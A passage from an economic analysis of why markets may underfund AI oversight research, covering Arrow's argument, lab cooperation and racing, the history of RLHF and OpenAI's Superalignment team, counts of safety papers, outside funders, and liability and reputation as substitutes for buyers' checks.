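His example of the second problem is the discovery, through elaborate tests, that a metal resists high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance also uses the finding, as does a researcher who tests related metals because of it. No patent law could let the discoverer charge all of them. Employees also take knowledge with them when they change jobs.

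Selling the knowledge directly is also awkward. A buyer doesn't know what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has no need to pay. To prove the value of its oversight method to a rival, a laboratory would have to explain the method, which would give away most of what it has to sell.

Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose results are used only in further research. Much of the theory of oversight is like this. For example, the theorems about prover-estimator debate may lead to a useful training method, but somebody else would probably build it.

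Arrow also saw that knowledge is used most widely when it is free, but that nobody then has a commercial reason to produce it. A firm that can charge for its knowledge, or hide it, has a reason to produce more, but fewer people benefit from each discovery. He concluded that the ideal level of research would require money from governments or other bodies whose decisions aren't based on profit and loss, though he admitted that these bodies would have great difficulty working out how much to spend.

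### Five laboratories and one method

Suppose five laboratories would each gain $30 million from an oversight method that costs $60 million to develop. Together they would gain $150 million, or $90 million after subtracting the development cost. But a laboratory that develops the method alone and publishes it would spend $60 million to gain $30 million, so none of them develops it.

They could split the cost, paying $12 million each and coming out $18 million ahead. But if four of them went ahead and paid $15 million each, the fifth would gain the full $30 million without paying. Each therefore has a reason to let the others organise it.

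Secrecy gives one of them a reason to go ahead alone. If the inventor keeps the method to itself and gains a further $50 million from its lead, it earns $80 million at a cost of $60 million. But the other four gain nothing, so $120 million of possible benefit is lost.

Secrecy may be even worse than that for the laboratories as a group. If the inventor's extra $50 million is all business taken from its rivals, the inventor is $20 million better off and the rivals are $50 million worse off, so the five together have lost $30 million, although customers may still have gained. If all five developed the method separately in secret, they would spend $300 million to gain $150 million, and none would have a lead.

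The extra $50 million also depends on customers noticing that the inventor's product has improved. Let $q$ be the share of that sum the laboratory actually collects. It pays for the method when

$$30 + 50q > 60,$$

which means that $q$ must be above 0.6. For code that either runs or crashes, $q$ could be close to 1. For the fifteen-year strategy report it is close to zero, and a secret method then earns the inventor little more than a published one. Buyers' ignorance and copying are separate problems, but on superhuman tasks the first removes the usual commercial solution to the second. The main exception is a laboratory that needs the method for its own research. If its own use were worth $70 million, it would pay whatever its customers noticed, and it could publish without making a loss.

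### What a laboratory can keep to itself

"Oversight" covers several things, and some are much easier to keep private than others.

| Part of oversight | Does one laboratory's use leave less for others? | Can a laboratory keep it private? |
|---|---|---|
| Published method | No | No |
| Test set with known answers | Yes, if models train on the answers | Yes, until it publishes |
| Records of past failures | No | Mostly, unless the failure was public |
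| Trained checker | Only the computing power it runs on | Yes, even while selling access |
| Staff know-how | A person's time, but not what she knows | Only until she changes employer |

An unpublished oversight method may be easier to keep secret than most inventions. Arrow thought that using information productively was bound to reveal at least part of it. But if a laboratory uses AI critics in training, outsiders see only the finished model, and they would struggle to work out from its answers how the laboratory judged answers during training. The same secrecy prevents customers from seeing that the laboratory put any effort into oversight.

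Test sets are unusual because publishing them can destroy their value. Once the questions and answers are public, a model may learn them in training, and a high score then means little. Laboratories therefore have a good reason to withhold tests that is unrelated to competition. An outside body could avoid the problem by keeping the tests private, running them on every laboratory's models and publishing only the scores.

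A laboratory can publish the idea behind a trained checker and keep the system itself secret. OpenAI did roughly this with its code reviewer, explaining the approach in a paper and selling access to the product. A rival that reads the paper still has to find the training data and pay for the computing power.

### Failure records and the case for making them public

Catalini and colleagues argue that markets systematically underprovide verification knowledge, test suites and tools because the benefits spread to people who don't pay for them. They are especially concerned about records of rare failures, unusual cases and eventual outcomes. A firm with a long record can recognise a new problem by its resemblance to an old one, without waiting to see how it turns out. In their model, this record makes every later check cheaper. If a new company pays $200 for a check, an established company whose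 record makes its checkers four times as efficient pays $50. Payments companies have this sort of advantage after years of settling fraud disputes.

Catalini and colleagues expect each firm to keep such records private as a "proprietary moat", so that other firms repeat errors it has already found. They want governments to build public registries of outcomes, require common formats for audits and incident reports in critical sectors, and pay independent testers who publish their findings.

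The two complaints here conflict. A firm has too little reason to compile a record if the benefits spread to everyone, but if the firm can use the record to keep competitors out, it has a strong reason to compile the record and an equally strong reason not to share it. In the same paper, Catalini and colleagues advise investors to look for companies with unique data on real-world outcomes, which would be poor advice if everyone else could use the data. Their claim about spillovers is more convincing for published tests and tools, and their claim about keeping competitors out for failure records.

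Laboratories also collect many failure records by serving customers, who complain when something goes wrong. For ordinary work, then, too little sharing seems a bigger problem than too few records. On superhuman tasks, there may be nothing to share until someone pays to find the failures, because neither the laboratory nor the customer knows that a strategy report, for example, was wrong.

Compulsory sharing also gives a laboratory a reason to look less carefully for failures, because it must publish every one it finds. A disclosure rule would work better if combined with a duty to test or with independent testers.

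### Cooperation between competitors

AI companies could solve some of these problems themselves by cooperating. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, examine why this is difficult, focusing mainly on the pressure to move quickly. Careful development takes time and money, and if coming first is valuable, each company can gain by being a little less careful than its rivals. When they all do this, they end up in about the same positions as before, but with riskier systems. This can happen even if no company copies another's research.

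They describe a company's choice with four payoffs. Let $a$ be what it gets if both it and its rival are careful, $b$ if only it is careful, $c$ if only the rival is careful and $d$ if neither is. If $p$ is the chance it gives to the rival being careful, it will be careful itself when

$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b \;>\; p\,c + (1-p)\,d.$$

Suppose $a=10$, $b=-5$, $c=14$ and $d=2$. The company will then be careless even if it is certain that its rival will be careful, because it would get 14 by cheating and only 10 by being careful. But if inspections reduced the gain from cheating, $c$, to 6, the company would be careful whenever it thought its rival at least 64 percent likely to be careful too. If the two also shared an oversight method that removed the loss from being careful alone, raising $b$ from −5 to 0, the threshold would fall to 33 percent.

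These invented numbers show why Askell and colleagues list five things that favour cooperation, one for each letter in the formula. Companies cooperate more readily when they trust each other, gain more from cooperating, lose less if a rival cheats, gain less by cheating themselves, and stand to lose more from a race in which everyone cuts corners. Joint safety research could help with several of these. Askell and colleagues suggest shared datasets, common benchmarks and joint work on verifying AI systems, as long as they comply with competition law. They acknowledge that companies find it hard to separate research results from their product plans.

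Their analysis assumes that arriving first brings at least a moderate advantage, and they present it as a study of the more pessimistic cases. Sometimes the company that arrives second does better, partly because it can use the leader's research for free. That would weaken the race but make copying a bigger problem.

Later work has concentrated on the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players took their opponent's earlier choices into account, and that those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This fits Askell and colleagues' emphasis on trust, although companies may not behave like players in a game. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximising firms that choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed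 rate. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model of this kind by Fudenberg and Koh, in which firms may race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. Such models can show when firms would wait for safety research to catch up, but not who would pay for it, because the research advances at the same rate whatever the firms do.

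The American nuclear industry shows that competitors can share safety knowledge. Plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, which everybody could see. The institute inspects plants and collects the best practices it finds. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes it as an unusually effective case of self-regulation, but stresses that the government could still take away an operator's licence.

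### Would a few large laboratories pay anyway?

The five laboratories in the example were the same size. If one of them served half the market and received half of the $150 million benefit, it would gain $75 million from a method that costs $60 million. It would pay for the method and could let the others have it free. Any laboratory with more than 40 percent of the benefit would do the same. Since a handful of companies dominate frontier AI, this is a serious objection to the fourth premise. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

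Arrow's paper supports both sides. A large corporation can run many research projects at once and absorb the failures, and a monopolist may find it easier to keep the benefits of an invention. But a monopolist also has less to gain from inventing. Suppose it already earns $100 million a year and an invention would raise this to $130 million. It would gain only $30 million a year, while a newcomer that took over the market with the same invention would gain $130 million.

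Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, suggests that even a sole provider may spend too little on safety. In the model, one company supplies an AI system to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The agencies bear the cost of such mistakes, so the problem doesn't depend on buyers' ignorance. The provider can make the system safer for all the agencies at once, or each agency can do further safety training for itself. The provider invests before it negotiates fees with each agency, so it receives only part of what the work is worth to them. The agencies would collectively be willing to pay for more safety work, but they negotiate separately.

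Suppose that in Tsoy's model the provider has half of the bargaining power and charges a subscription, and the value of its safety data to an agency grows with the square root of the amount. If the agencies also do some safety training themselves, the provider does only about a quarter as much as would be best for the industry's profits. The agencies make up the difference, so their chatbots end up just as safe, but each agency pays separately for work that the provider could have done once.

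That result is reassuring about chatbots that give bad advice on cancelled holidays, because a travel agency can recognise the fault and collect examples of it. A company that buys a fifteen-year strategy report can't make up for missing oversight in this way. Tsoy also limits the model to everyday errors that more training data can reduce, and leaves out catastrophic risks.

A larger market share doesn't give a laboratory a reason to prevent harm to people outside the market either. Suppose the method in the example would also prevent $100 million of harm to the public. Developing it would then be worth up to $250 million, but a laboratory that owned the whole market would pay at most $150 million.

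### Too little research or too little sharing?

Competing laboratories do not hide everything they learn about safety. They have published much of the research on critics and debate described earlier, and *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) reviews their published safety work and considers which topics companies are likely to pursue. A laboratory may publish to attract researchers or reassure regulators, or because a rival's accident could damage it too. But papers mostly contain methods, which are difficult to sell anyway. A company can publish them and still keep its failure records and best checkers secret.

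Laboratories can publish many papers and still do too little research of some kinds. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* distinguishes improvements to established techniques from exploratory work. Companies have refined RLHF extensively without being forced to, because it made their products better. The paper expresses a strong suspicion that companies do too little exploratory safety research, which has high initial costs and also benefits competitors. It does not measure the shortfall, but Arrow predicted this pattern.

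Oversight therefore seems to suffer from both too little research and too little sharing, but in different areas. The main problem for exploratory work on superhuman tasks is too little research, since rivals can copy the results and customers can't see the benefit. Laboratories already have commercial reasons to produce failure records and trained checkers for ordinary work, so the main problem there is that they share too little. Private test sets for difficult tasks may have both problems, because they are expensive to build and lose their value if they leak.

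*Position* (2025) uses Arrow's argument to support a remedy for too little sharing: requiring frontier laboratories to release small "analog" versions of their models, so that outside researchers could develop safety tools that also work on the large ones. According to the paper, this would take one extra training run, in which the small model learns from the large one. The remedy could help with faults that both models have, but it would help less with errors that appear only on tasks the small model cannot do. Those tasks include many where customers most need better oversight.

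A funder could make the same mistake in reverse by paying a laboratory for exploratory research and letting it keep the results secret. The grant would produce a method, but the other four laboratories would not have it. If the funder paid the $60 million on condition that the laboratory publish, all five could use the method, and public money would have paid for research that none of them would have funded alone.

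## What laboratories and outside funders have paid for

RLHF was exploratory safety research before it became a standard part of commercial training. Its history shows when a laboratory began to pay for a method of oversight and which parts of the original plan it paid for.

### How a safety project became a product

Researchers were training AI on human judgments long before chatbots. Lambert's slides on the history of RLHF begin in 2008 with TAMER, a system by Knox and Stone that learned from people's ratings of its actions. In 2017, Paul Christiano of OpenAI and several colleagues trained AI to play Atari games by having people choose the better of two clips. Two years later, OpenAI researchers applied the method to language models.

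Christiano has explained that he saw RLHF as a first step towards something harder. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, judge a model's actions by their likely consequences, and to train the model on those judgments. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because consequences are hard to evaluate. One remedy he had in mind was amplification. A person with many copies of an AI assistant can usually do a task better than alone, so developers could train a new model to imitate the whole team, give people copies of that model, and repeat the process. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought human judgment was too expensive to be practical for training AI. Amplification and debate both depended on such training, so he set out to show that the basic version worked.

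Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate. He built the team that worked on language models, and Christiano took it over when Irving left for DeepMind. After a follow-up project, RLHF seemed ready for production. Some team members began applying it to OpenAI's products, and their work grew into a separate team under Ryan Lowe. Christiano's team also began to study tasks on which people needed AI's help. Leike took over when Christiano left at the start of 2021. OpenAI had thus moved the part of the plan that made its models more helpful into a product team, while the safety researchers kept the part meant for work people could not judge.

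People disagree about whether the market would have produced RLHF without them. Soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Christiano argued that the method was not very important to revenue, because training a model to imitate good human answers worked nearly as well. He also thought others would eventually have developed it. A critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT had attracted about $10 billion in extra investment to AI. The critic added that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF training in the meantime, except Anthropic, which shared much of its staff with the original group. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to a convenient chat window and to a public that hadn't noticed how good the models already were.

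If the critic is right, commercial researchers overlooked a very profitable method for years, and people worried about safety had to develop it for them. If Christiano is right, the safety researchers' work mostly made the method available sooner. Either way, companies paid for it once it worked, which is hard to reconcile with a blanket claim that laboratories won't pay for oversight. But anyone who typed a question into ChatGPT could see the benefits of RLHF. A better way to judge a fifteen-year strategy report would be harder to sell, because customers could not see its benefits so easily.

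Christiano's list of remaining work included training AI to give more correct answers where human overseers can't easily judge the results and no other feedback is available. He also said he was wrong by a factor of about 100 when he expected debate and task-splitting to start working on a mid-sized version of GPT-3. So laboratories may have spent little on these methods in the early years because their models were too weak. An economist looking only at the spending could easily mistake this for a market failure.

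### The Superalignment team

OpenAI made its largest public commitment to oversight in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work on controlling AI much more capable than people. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by that date, spread over four years. Because this was a fixed amount, if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2 percent of the new total.

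The team, whose research included the work on weak-to-strong generalisation, lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and people familiar with the team told Fortune that it had never received anything close to 20 percent. According to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Leike then announced that he would continue AI-assisted safety research at Anthropic.

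This is what one would expect if oversight of superhuman AI brought in no revenue, because the team would then depend on its leaders' influence and lose out when product teams wanted the same chips. But a quarrel among OpenAI's leaders could also explain the team's end. Sutskever had joined the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and a team can lose its leaders over such a quarrel however useful its work is. Leike's move also means that Anthropic gained part of what OpenAI lost. The episode is better evidence that a laboratory's promise about oversight is easily broken than that the industry as a whole cut its spending.

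### What laboratories disclose about current work

Laboratories rarely publish what they spend on oversight, but more is known about what they are working on. Google DeepMind's safety plan of April 2025 makes "amplified oversight", its term for scalable oversight, central to its approach to misaligned AI. The company's researchers have since trained models through debate.

Laboratories also use AI judges in training. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, published in 2022, a model evaluates outputs against a written set of principles, which reduces the need for human raters. This form of oversight is commercially attractive because human feedback is slow and expensive to collect. Suppose a laboratory needs a million comparisons, which cost $2 each from human raters and 2 cents each from an AI judge. The AI judge saves $1.98 million even if it misses the same errors as the human raters. A laboratory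 could therefore spend heavily on AI supervision without getting any better at finding errors that people miss.

An AI that replaces a human rater is cheaper than one that helps the rater notice more, and a laboratory needs only the first to train a model on more data. This may be why *Comprehension Audits* reported no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, although AI judges and code reviewers are common.

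### Thirty-one papers out of eighty

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* provides the most direct evidence of the kinds of safety research that laboratories neglect. Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy collected papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included technical work on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and assigned each paper to one research area. The corrected version of September 2024 covers 80 papers, including some that a fault in their code had excluded from the first version.

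They also considered whether companies had reason to pursue each area, regardless of what those companies had published. They asked whether the research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. The last column of the table gives their tentative predictions.

| Area | Papers | Expected effort by companies |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Likely to continue |
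| Mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 | Likely to continue |
| Robustness (performing reliably on unusual inputs) | 10 | Likely to continue |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Likely to continue |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Some increase |
| Honest AI | 3 | Some increase |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Some increase |
| Safety by design (alternatives to current methods with stronger guarantees) | 2 | Little incentive |
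| Model organisms of misalignment (models built to show a fault) | 1 | Little incentive |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | Little incentive |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 0 | Some increase |

Scalable oversight belongs to the first area, which covers better ways of using human preferences when people might struggle to judge AI outputs. That area has more papers than any other, and it is not among the three that Delaney, Guest and Williams expected to progress slowly without outside money. This seems to weaken the argument that laboratories underprovide oversight, because a funder who believed the argument would have given money to the field where the companies were already most active.

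The heading, however, covers both RLHF and constitutional AI, which companies already use, and debate and amplification. Delaney, Guest and Williams argue that RLHF protects a company's reputation by preventing offensive answers, and makes its models much more helpful. They consider debate and amplification too undeveloped to help current products, so these methods do less for a company's reputation. Within the category, they expect companies to concentrate on methods that are nearly ready, "because pay-offs will be quicker and more likely". This is close to what the argument predicts, so the study supports the argument on debate and amplification but contradicts it on human feedback as a whole.

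The published totals don't divide the 31 papers between the two kinds of work. At least one concerns scalable oversight, because a member of the team has confirmed that the category includes OpenAI's prover-verifier research, the maths experiment that Leike described. If ten of the papers were about methods for work that people cannot judge, such methods would make up 12.5 percent of all the papers in the study, as much as robustness. If only three were, the share would be under 4 percent, the same as for honest AI, which the study lists as an area with few papers.

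Even a full division would not show which work companies do for money. The study's incentive analysis left out the values of founders and staff, although concern about AI risk was an important motive for founding all three companies. Its results suggest that values matter. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, which Delaney, Guest and Williams thought might reflect the company's history more than any commercial incentive. They expected research on model organisms to bring a company little credit and possibly legal trouble, yet Anthropic researchers pioneered it. Many oversight papers could likewise come from people who would do the work whether or not it paid.

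### What a count of papers misses

*IAPS* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), a LessWrong post about the study, called counting papers crude because it ignores their quality and sometimes misses valuable work that never becomes a paper. In the comments, Arthur Conmy reported that the data missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability output in the period. He also objected that the category "enhancing human feedback" seemed to include almost any paper on further training of a finished model that mentioned aligning the model with something. A member of the study's team replied that Conmy had looked at an automated classification, which the team had later corrected by hand. The team member acknowledged that their search had missed papers, since it found only those listed on a company's website or with certain keywords in the title.

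If the search missed many interpretability papers, as Conmy complains, human feedback's 39 percent share is too high. If the category is too broad, which is Conmy's other complaint, even an accurate share would overstate the attention companies give to scalable oversight. Neither complaint suggests that the companies published more scalable oversight research than the study found. A small inconsistency is also a reason not to rely on exact figures. The study's discussion of interpretability attributes 12 of 17 papers to Anthropic, although the corrected total is 19.

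Some research doesn't appear in papers. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a newer database, still lacked a good way to include posts from LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and other blogs, though its compiler was looking for one. Ryan Greenblatt, whose own organisation works outside the large laboratories, thought counting papers was a bad strategy in any case. He thought the total amount of safety research done outside the laboratories was competitive with the amount done inside them, and had probably contributed more to safety.

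Unpublished work is a bigger problem, because companies don't withhold research at random. Delaney, Guest and Williams point out that a paper on making AI both safer and more capable can help competitors. Suppose a laboratory completes 20 projects on judging computer code and five on the theory of debate. It publishes all five theory papers but only five on code, because rivals could use the other 15 in their products. Outsiders see five papers of each kind and conclude that the laboratory cares equally about both, when it completed four times as many projects on code.

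A low count is therefore weak evidence of neglect when the research would soon improve a product. It is stronger evidence that theoretical work on tasks beyond human judgment is neglected, since a company has less to lose by publishing that work. It still isn't conclusive, because staff may not bother to write up a result, or may keep a method quiet hoping it will become useful. But companies are more likely to keep secret the kinds of oversight that the market already supports than the kinds it neglects.

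### A larger count, to March 2025

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger collection of 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (the same three, plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. With the help of an AI model, they classified 1,178 papers as research on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. After adjusting for how many of a paper's authors worked at each institution, they found that such research made up 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities'.

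The collection of 383 papers covers more companies, a longer period and a broader subject than the collection of 80, including bias, privacy and policy, so the difference in size doesn't show growth. Its eight categories put scalable oversight under "alignment" with RLHF and everything else that makes a model behave as people intend, so it is no better than the smaller collection at isolating that work. Company research had become increasingly concentrated in alignment and testing.

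Strauss and colleagues also ran a separate keyword search for particular risks and settings in the titles and abstracts of all the papers, which is more useful for the argument. The numbers below are again adjusted for authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers | Companies' share |
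|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 1,527 | 3,578 | 30% |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 46% |
| Behaviour, including sycophancy and persuasion | 6 | 16 | 27% |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 20% |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 15% |
| Misinformation, including spam and phishing | 8 | 53 | 13% |

Companies wrote 30 percent of all the papers but 46 percent of those on accuracy. Customers complain when a chatbot invents a court case or writes code that doesn't work. The companies' share was lowest for misinformation, which mostly harms people other than the customer who generates it. Sycophancy and persuasion, which users may like or fail to notice, fell in between. This is roughly the pattern to expect if companies let revenue guide their research.

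The numbers are small, though, and the gaps may have more ordinary explanations. Universities have medical schools, which would account for much of the difference in medicine. A keyword search also does not separate papers about obvious hallucinations from papers about errors that nobody would notice, which are the errors that matter for superhuman tasks. Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial incentives and on a preoccupation with existential risk, which they think draws attention away from products already in use. That preoccupation would increase spending on scalable oversight, which is another reason to doubt that customer demand explains the companies' many alignment papers.

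Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that their data also seem to be missing OpenAI's main paper on using RLHF to make language models follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. They count 17,709 citations for all of OpenAI's generative AI research, and including that paper would have raised the total by almost three quarters.

There is some evidence that institutions published less in 2024 than in 2023. The fall was steepest at Google DeepMind, which may be holding research back for competitive reasons and has also shifted towards building its Gemini models. But publications also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which don't sell chatbots, so commercial secrecy probably doesn't explain the whole decline. If companies are becoming more secretive, future publication counts will increasingly underestimate their work.

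### What governments and donors have paid for

Outside funders have set up several programmes that could pay for scalable oversight. The table lists four for which the amounts are public.

| Programme | Date | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment grants, with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt | December 2023 | $10 million | Scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation, interpretability and related work |
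| Safeguarded AI, run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency | 2024 | £59 million | AI with mathematical guarantees of safety |
| Open Philanthropy's call for technical safety research | February 2025 | About $40 million | 21 areas, including how models exploit flaws in human oversight |
| The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute | July 2025 | £15 million at launch, £27 million by February 2026 | Alignment and control, including the theory of debate |

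The largest British sum went to Safeguarded AI, which takes a different approach. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* classes its work as safety by design, one of three areas the paper lists as likely to offer companies little incentive for research. By that standard, the agency chose well. The other three programmes total less than $100 million, and that money also covers interpretability, control and much else. None of these amounts is for scalable oversight alone.

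The Alignment Project comes closest to funding the research that markets are said to neglect. It offers grants of up to £1 million, and Amazon Web Services contributes computing power. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, planned in 2017 to move OpenAI from RLHF to debate. Government money now funds some of the work that the product team did not pursue.

Anthropic also backed the project at its launch, and OpenAI added £5.6 million in early 2026. Both laboratories could have spent the money on their own researchers and kept the results. Paying into a common fund makes sense for companies in the position of the five laboratories that could share the cost of a method. It would also make sense as a modestly priced way to stay on good terms with a government that tests their models.

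OpenAI's £5.6 million is new money for oversight only if it did not come from the company's own oversight budget. An outsider would need to see that budget before and after the contribution to tell. Even if the money did come from that budget, independent researchers would now do the work and rivals could read the results.

An outside grant can also be worth making even if companies would eventually have paid for the research. Delaney, Guest and Williams expected companies to take up control once researchers elsewhere had shown that it was promising. In 2024 they knew of only one paper explicitly about control, by Greenblatt and others, and none of the three companies had published any. If a grant produces a working method in 2027 that a laboratory would otherwise have developed in 2030, the method is available three years sooner. The grant is most valuable if, during those years, laboratories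 train models whose work nobody can check. It is least valuable if the method has to wait for a better model, as debate did in the days of GPT-3.

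## Reputation, liability, insurance and audits as substitutes for the buyer's own check

A passenger cannot inspect an aircraft's wings, and a patient cannot tell by looking at a pill whether it works. Both buy anyway, because other people check for them or pay if something goes wrong. Before a company can sell a new drug, regulators usually require trials comparing patients who took it with patients who did not. After a plane crash, investigators look for the cause, and the manufacturer may face lawsuits and lost orders. Investors rely on auditors who test a sample of a company's transactions. If similar arrangements worked for AI, laboratories could lose money over errors that their customers would not have found themselves.

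### When future sales keep a seller honest

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a seller will keep a promise about quality that no court enforces. Their buyers cannot judge the product before paying, but they find out afterwards and tell everyone else at no cost, so a seller who cheats once loses all his future customers. He will still cheat if his price only just covers his costs, because those future sales would have earned him nothing. To keep him honest, buyers have to pay enough above cost that the future profit he would lose is worth more today than what he gains by cheating once. Adam Smith described a similar premium in 1776, writing that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workmen because customers trusted them with precious metals.

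The condition can be extended to sellers who may never be caught. Let $g$ be the seller's yearly profit on a contract when he is honest, $s$ what he saves each year by skipping the oversight he promised, $r$ the interest rate, and $p$ the chance in any year that customers discover he is skipping it. Honesty is worth $g(1+r)/r$ today, counting this year's profit. Cheating until discovery is worth $(g+s)(1+r)/(r+p)$. Honesty is worth more when

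$$g > \frac{rs}{p}.$$

If discovery is certain, $p$ is 1 and this is Klein and Leffler's condition. In the earlier strategy-report example, oversight cost $40,000 per contract. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the seller needs the following profit to stay honest.

| Chance of discovery in a year | Profit needed per contract |
|---|---|
| 100% | $4,000 |
| 5% | $80,000 |
| 1% | $400,000 |
| 0% | No amount is enough |

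The oversight saved the buyer $120,000, which leaves at most $80,000 to reward the seller after the cost of the oversight. Reputation can therefore work here if the chance of discovery is at least 5 percent a year. That is much lower than the 50 percent break-even point in the earlier calculation, where the buyer paid nothing extra for quality and the seller risked losing only one contract. But if nobody ever traces an error to the seller, a higher price just gives a careless seller more money.

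An error can also come to light without hurting the seller who made it. Klein and Leffler note that when buyers cannot tell which firm made a product, the whole industry loses sales if quality is bad, so each firm has too little reason to avoid it. A company might draft its strategy with AI models from three laboratories and have a consultant rewrite the result. Ten years later, the company would struggle to tell whose assumption had been wrong.

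A mistake correctly traced to a seller is some evidence of carelessness, but not proof. In the example, careful sellers still got one report in fifty wrong, compared with one in ten for careless sellers. A customer would need to check many reports to be confident that a seller was careless. If customers left after any mistake, careful sellers would lose business too.

Laboratories do have some advantages. Klein and Leffler point out that customers learn about a large firm faster, because their friends and colleagues are more likely to have bought from it. They also note that a firm stands to lose any investment it cannot resell, such as advertising, so a well-known brand works like a deposit. A laboratory that sells code and strategy advice under one name has a reason to avoid scandals in either, since it could lose customers for both. But the buyer of a strategy report can learn only a little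 about the report from the laboratory's good record on code.

### Who pays when a doctor relies on a wrong answer

Liability had a larger effect than any other safeguard in the experiment with students, but there it was imposed by software that prevented sellers from undertreating. A real market needs a legal rule for who pays. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) compares holding the laboratory liable with holding liable the professional who uses its AI.

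In one example, a doctor is deciding whether to perform risky surgery. She can buy a recommendation from an AI and then pay to check whether the AI hallucinated, although her check may miss it. If the AI has hallucinated, its recommendation is no better than a coin toss. The AI laboratory chooses how much to spend on accuracy, and the doctor cannot see the amount.

De Chiara and colleagues illustrate part of their analysis with a numerical example, in which amounts can be read as thousands of dollars. Surgery is worth $4,000 to the doctor. Three in ten patients are unsuitable for it, and operating on one of them does $20,000 of harm to the patient and $4,000 of harm to the doctor's reputation. A check costs $200 and catches 80 percent of hallucinations.

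If the doctor is liable, the model's formulas imply that she ignores an AI that is reliable less than about 14 percent of the time. Between 14 and 89 percent, she checks its recommendations to operate, and above 89 percent she follows them unchecked. These choices are also best for society, given the AI's accuracy. But the laboratory spends nothing to improve it, because the doctor won't pay for spending she cannot see and the laboratory doesn't pay for the harm.

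If the laboratory is liable, the doctor follows every recommendation to operate without checking it, however unreliable the AI is. The laboratory now has a reason to invest, though. It pays when the patient is unsuitable, the AI hallucinates and the coin toss comes out in favour of surgery. If $\rho$ is the share of the time that the AI is reliable, the expected damages per patient, in dollars, are

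$$0.3 \times (1-\rho) \times 0.5 \times 20{,}000 = 3{,}000\,(1-\rho).$$

Each percentage point of reliability saves the laboratory $30. If the doctor checked and caught 80 percent of hallucinations, each point would save the laboratory only $6, so customers who are better at checking can make a laboratory less careful.

De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the professional liable can be better than making the laboratory liable only when it leads to worthwhile checking. On a superhuman task, the professional's check would catch very little, which favours making the laboratory liable. But if customers could observe accuracy, professional liability would produce the best result for both accuracy and checking, because the laboratory could charge for accuracy.

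In the model, the harm always comes to light. If patients could trace only one injury in twenty to the AI, an added point of reliability would save the laboratory $1.50 instead of $30. Courts could in principle make up for the untraced injuries by awarding twenty times the harm for each traced one, but they would need to know how many injuries went untraced, and this remedy would not work if patients could trace none of them.

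An AI company can also accept liability by contract. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers against copyright claims over its AI's output. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract customers and commit the company to preventing infringement. Copyright owners look for copies of their own work and have a reason to sue, so infringement is much easier to trace than a bad assumption in a strategy report.

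The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and does not require injured people to prove that the producer was careless. They generally must still show that the product was defective and caused the damage, although courts can presume either in some technically complex cases. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company misled by a strategy report would have to rely on its contract or other law.

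### Certificates that only some buyers understand

Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, compare liability with certification and minimum standards. Two firms each choose between a cheap, fast model and a more reliable one that is slower and costs more to run. The reliable firm can buy a truthful certificate, but only some users understand it. If $\lambda$ is the share who do, $v$ the value of the extra reliability and $\ell$ the cost of waiting longer, the average user thinks the reliable model is better by

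$$\lambda v - \ell.$$

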